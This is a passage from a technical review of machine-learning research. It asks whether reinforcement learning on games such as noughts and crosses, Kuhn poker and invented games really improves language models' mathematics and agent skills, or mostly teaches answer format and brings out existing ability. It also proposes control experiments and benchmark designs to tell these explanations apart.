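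The next table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and other subjects. The models in the SFT column were trained to imitate 25,000 winning games played by Qwen3-32B.

| Starting model | Before | SFT on games | Self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
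| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play helped every model. The researchers repeated the training of Qwen3-4B-Base with three random seeds and got a score within about half a point of 44.5 each time, which rules out noise as an explanation. Leaked test questions in the training games are not a plausible explanation either. The remaining explanations are format learning and elicitation. The table gives a reason to suspect them, since the three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while the two models already trained in following instructions or reasoning gained 2.0 and 1.4.

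The early games also suggest that the base model had trouble answering at all. At the start of training, games lasted an average of 1.69 moves, and the model wrote 4,061 tokens of reasoning per move. A complete game of noughts and crosses takes at least five moves, so many of these games must have ended because of an invalid reply. By step 128, games lasted 7.63 moves and the model wrote 1,609 tokens per move. A model that learns to keep its reasoning short and give a valid answer will also do better on mathematics tests.

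Results on other games suggest the same. Liu and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter model against Gemini 2.0 Flash on three games it hadn't practised. Self-play training raised its win rate in Pig, a dice game, from 0.2% to 99.8%, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 97.6% of its Pig games. Across the three practised games and the three new ones, the instruction-tuned model did almost as well as the game-trained model, with an average win rate of 57.6% compared with 59.5%. The base model averaged 18.7%, and it won fewer games of noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker than a player choosing moves at random.

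### Which controls rule out format and elicitation

Liu and colleagues argue that learning the reply format doesn't fully explain their gains, because training against a fixed opponent didn't produce them. After training on Kuhn poker against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the base model averaged 33.4% on the eight benchmarks, slightly below its starting score. Training against a Mistral model lowered the average to 29.6%, while self-play on the same game raised it to 43.4%. All these runs used the same reply format, so practising it was not enough by itself to produce the gains.

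But the runs also differed in how much the model could learn from the rewards. At first it lost every game against Gemini, so the outcomes gave it nothing to learn from. In self-play, one side nearly always wins, so the model gets a useful comparison from the start, including between valid and invalid replies. A control closer to the placebo rewards described earlier would use self-play in which invalid replies still lose but a coin toss decides all other games. If mathematics scores rose just as much, skill at the games couldn't be the cause.

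Liu and colleagues also looked for reasoning habits that might have carried over from games to mathematics, using GPT-4.1 to classify 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. The researchers describe this as near-perfect transfer, but similar frequencies don't show that the habit came from the games. Working through cases is common in mathematics anyway, so it would help to have the same count for a model trained on mathematics alone.

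In a separate run, ordinary RL on mathematics raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average to 46.0%, only slightly above the 44.5% from games. Training on mathematics and then on games gave about 48%. Mathematics alone added 12.0 points and games alone added 10.5, but the two together added only about 14. We would expect this overlap if both kinds of training mostly brought out the same existing ability.

A study from October 2026 tested this more directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, had a language model invent 26 new two-player games, checked them by having a second model program each game independently, and added the three games from SPIRAL. They then trained models to imitate Qwen3-32B playing these games against itself. For comparison, they trained other copies on Qwen3-32B's solutions to logic, spatial and mathematics problems, and on the game data with all the reasoning removed.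 These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, in percent:

| What the model imitated | Average of 13 benchmarks | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (starting model) | 45.5 | 32.5 |
| Moves in games, without reasoning | 28.8 | 10.7 |
| Reasoning about problems that aren't games | 60.8 | 40.6 |
| Reasoning about SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 39.6 |
| Reasoning about the full set of games | 62.5 | 45.7 |

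The training in the second row taught the model to answer immediately in 99.9% of cases, so it isn't a clean test of format. It does show that putting answers in the required place can't explain the gains. In the third and fourth rows, training on reasoning about three simple games helped as much as training on reasoning about ordinary problems, so most of the improvement must come from imitating a strong model's reasoning, not from anything special about games.

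After this imitation, further self-play on SPIRAL's games added little. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 1.9 points, and three other models gained between 0.2 and 1.1. In the original experiment, self-play added 10.5 points to the same base model, on a somewhat different set of tests. The gains after imitation may be overstated, because the self-play scores appear to come from the best of seven checkpoints, while the imitation scores come from the end of training. Self-play on the larger set of games, with an improved method of calculating advantages, added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

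The full set of games improved mathematics scores by 5.1 points more than the ordinary problems did, although 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. This is harder to explain as elicitation alone. Li and colleagues think the arithmetic in the new betting and trading games helped. With the amount of data held constant, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 also raised the average score from 59.1% to 63.5%. But about 1,000 recorded games were enough to reach 62.3%, and more data from the same games hardly helped. Since the model improved this much from so few examples, it probably had most of the ability already.

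*GlyphBench* (2026) offers a good design for measuring how much games contribute. It starts three RL runs from the same Qwen3.5-4B checkpoint, one on games, one on mathematics and one on programming, and tests all three on the same reasoning problems. Every run gives the model practice in reasoning and answering, so a benefit specific to games should appear as a difference between the runs.

The starting model's settings also matter. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a search program ranked the possible moves in each game, and models learned from those rankings. Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate on unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%, and its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 36.6%. With Qwen3-8B, the transfer depended on how the researchers configured the model's thinking. This dependence would be surprising if the training simply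 added a general planning skill.

### Leaving out one kind of task

When many games are available, researchers can test transfer by training a model on all but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for every game. This makes the result less dependent on a lucky choice of test games, such as the map-drawing game that dominated the Playpen result.

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) applied this leave-one-out design to PAPRIKA, a method for teaching models to gather information over several turns. Its tasks include twenty questions and guessing a city by asking questions. Training starts with SFT and continues with a variant of DPO. The DPO stage improved the results in every comparison. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with PAPRIKA also beat the starting model at Wordle with words that didn't have five letters, over 1,000 rounds and three random seeds.

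The Wordle variant is fairly close to the training tasks, since the model still guesses a word and uses the feedback. Leaving out a whole kind of task is a more demanding test, but how demanding depends on which tasks remain in training. If a model has practised twenty questions, guessing a city is hardly new, because both games reward questions that split the remaining possibilities evenly. A stricter version would leave out all the guessing games and test on something like a text adventure. Researchers could also train another copy of the model on a single unrelated task with the same turn-taking format. Any improvement that both copies show would then be due to the format or to general practice at acting in turns.

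### Agents in unfamiliar environments

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. The environments included WebShop (a simulated online shop), ALFWorld (household tasks in text form) and SearchQA (answering questions with a search tool). Most agents improved in environments they hadn't trained in, but much less than in the one they had trained in, and some got worse. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 7.67 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 18.48 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.

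Searching for facts and searching for products both involve writing a query, reading results and deciding whether to look further. The 18-point gain could reflect a better search strategy, or just learning how to issue a valid command. Reporting valid actions separately from success, as in Playpen, would help distinguish the two. Briefly training the model to issue commands in WebShop, with no reward for buying the right product, would show how much of the gain valid commands alone could explain.

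*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of which features of a training environment help an agent in other environments, provides some evidence against a purely superficial explanation of transfer. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, improved results in SciWorld, a set of text-based science tasks, more than training on the more realistic ALFWorld did. If transfer came mainly from similar wording and commands, one would expect ALFWorld to be the better preparation.

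They found that environments helped more when they gave the agent plenty of information to process and required more planning. Letting the agent reason step by step during RL also preserved its performance elsewhere, even when it didn't raise the score in the training environment. An initial round of SFT protected old abilities during RL but weakened generalization to fields the SFT data didn't cover. These findings suggest that agents carry over a habit of planning. It is still unclear whether RL created that habit or brought it out, because a base model may plan well when told to.

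### How training and test tasks should be related

A test that is too close to the training tasks can't rule out recall, but a test can also be too distant. If it has nothing in common with the training tasks, the model learned nothing specific that could help, so any gain must come from something general, such as a tidier format or longer reasoning. Failure on such a test is also weak evidence of how well the model learned what it was trained on.

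*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this problem. It has 240 office tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and law, divided into 24 groups of five training tasks and five test tasks. Each group is set in one simulated business, which follows rules that an agent couldn't know in advance, such as which sponsors have priority or when an invoice expires. Each training task reveals some of the rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways. For example, a test task might require both the priority rule and a rule about blacklisted companies, though no training task used both rules.

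An agent can't have learned these rules in pretraining, and copying a training answer won't help. The same is true of the string functions that Yuan and colleagues invented, but these tasks are closer to ordinary work.

The agents in this study learned without any change to their weights, by writing themselves notes and instructions that they kept for the test tasks. Their accuracy rose by up to 16.44 points. An agent that had been told all the rules scored 91.6%, and none of the learning agents came close to that, so they failed to learn most of what the training tasks offered. Researchers could use the same tasks to test RL or SFT.

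The way Zhou and colleagues selected the tasks partly explains why learning helped at all. They kept a group of tasks only if a trial agent scored roughly 40–60% without training, improved by about 10 to 30 points after seeing the training tasks with their answers, and stayed below 80%. This is a sensible way to find tasks that can measure learning, but it makes the average gain weak evidence of how much learning would help with office work in general. The selection has less effect on comparisons between agents or between ways of learning.

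The most useful comparison for judging generality is between groups of tasks. An agent that has learned one company's rules should improve on that company's test tasks but not on those of a company with different rules. If it improves equally on both, it has probably learned how to handle this kind of test. Zhou and colleagues found that agents given the correct answers improved most reliably within their own group but sometimes got worse on others. When agents were given only the scores of their own attempts, their gains carried over better to other groups.

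Researchers could build a game benchmark on the same plan. Playpen's new games share some elements with the trained ones, since Codenames also uses clues and guesses, but nobody planned which skills each game would need. In a planned benchmark, some test games would require a particular strategy from training, and others would use the same message format without requiring that strategy. If a model improved more on the first set than on the second, that would be evidence that it had learned the strategy and could use it in a new game.
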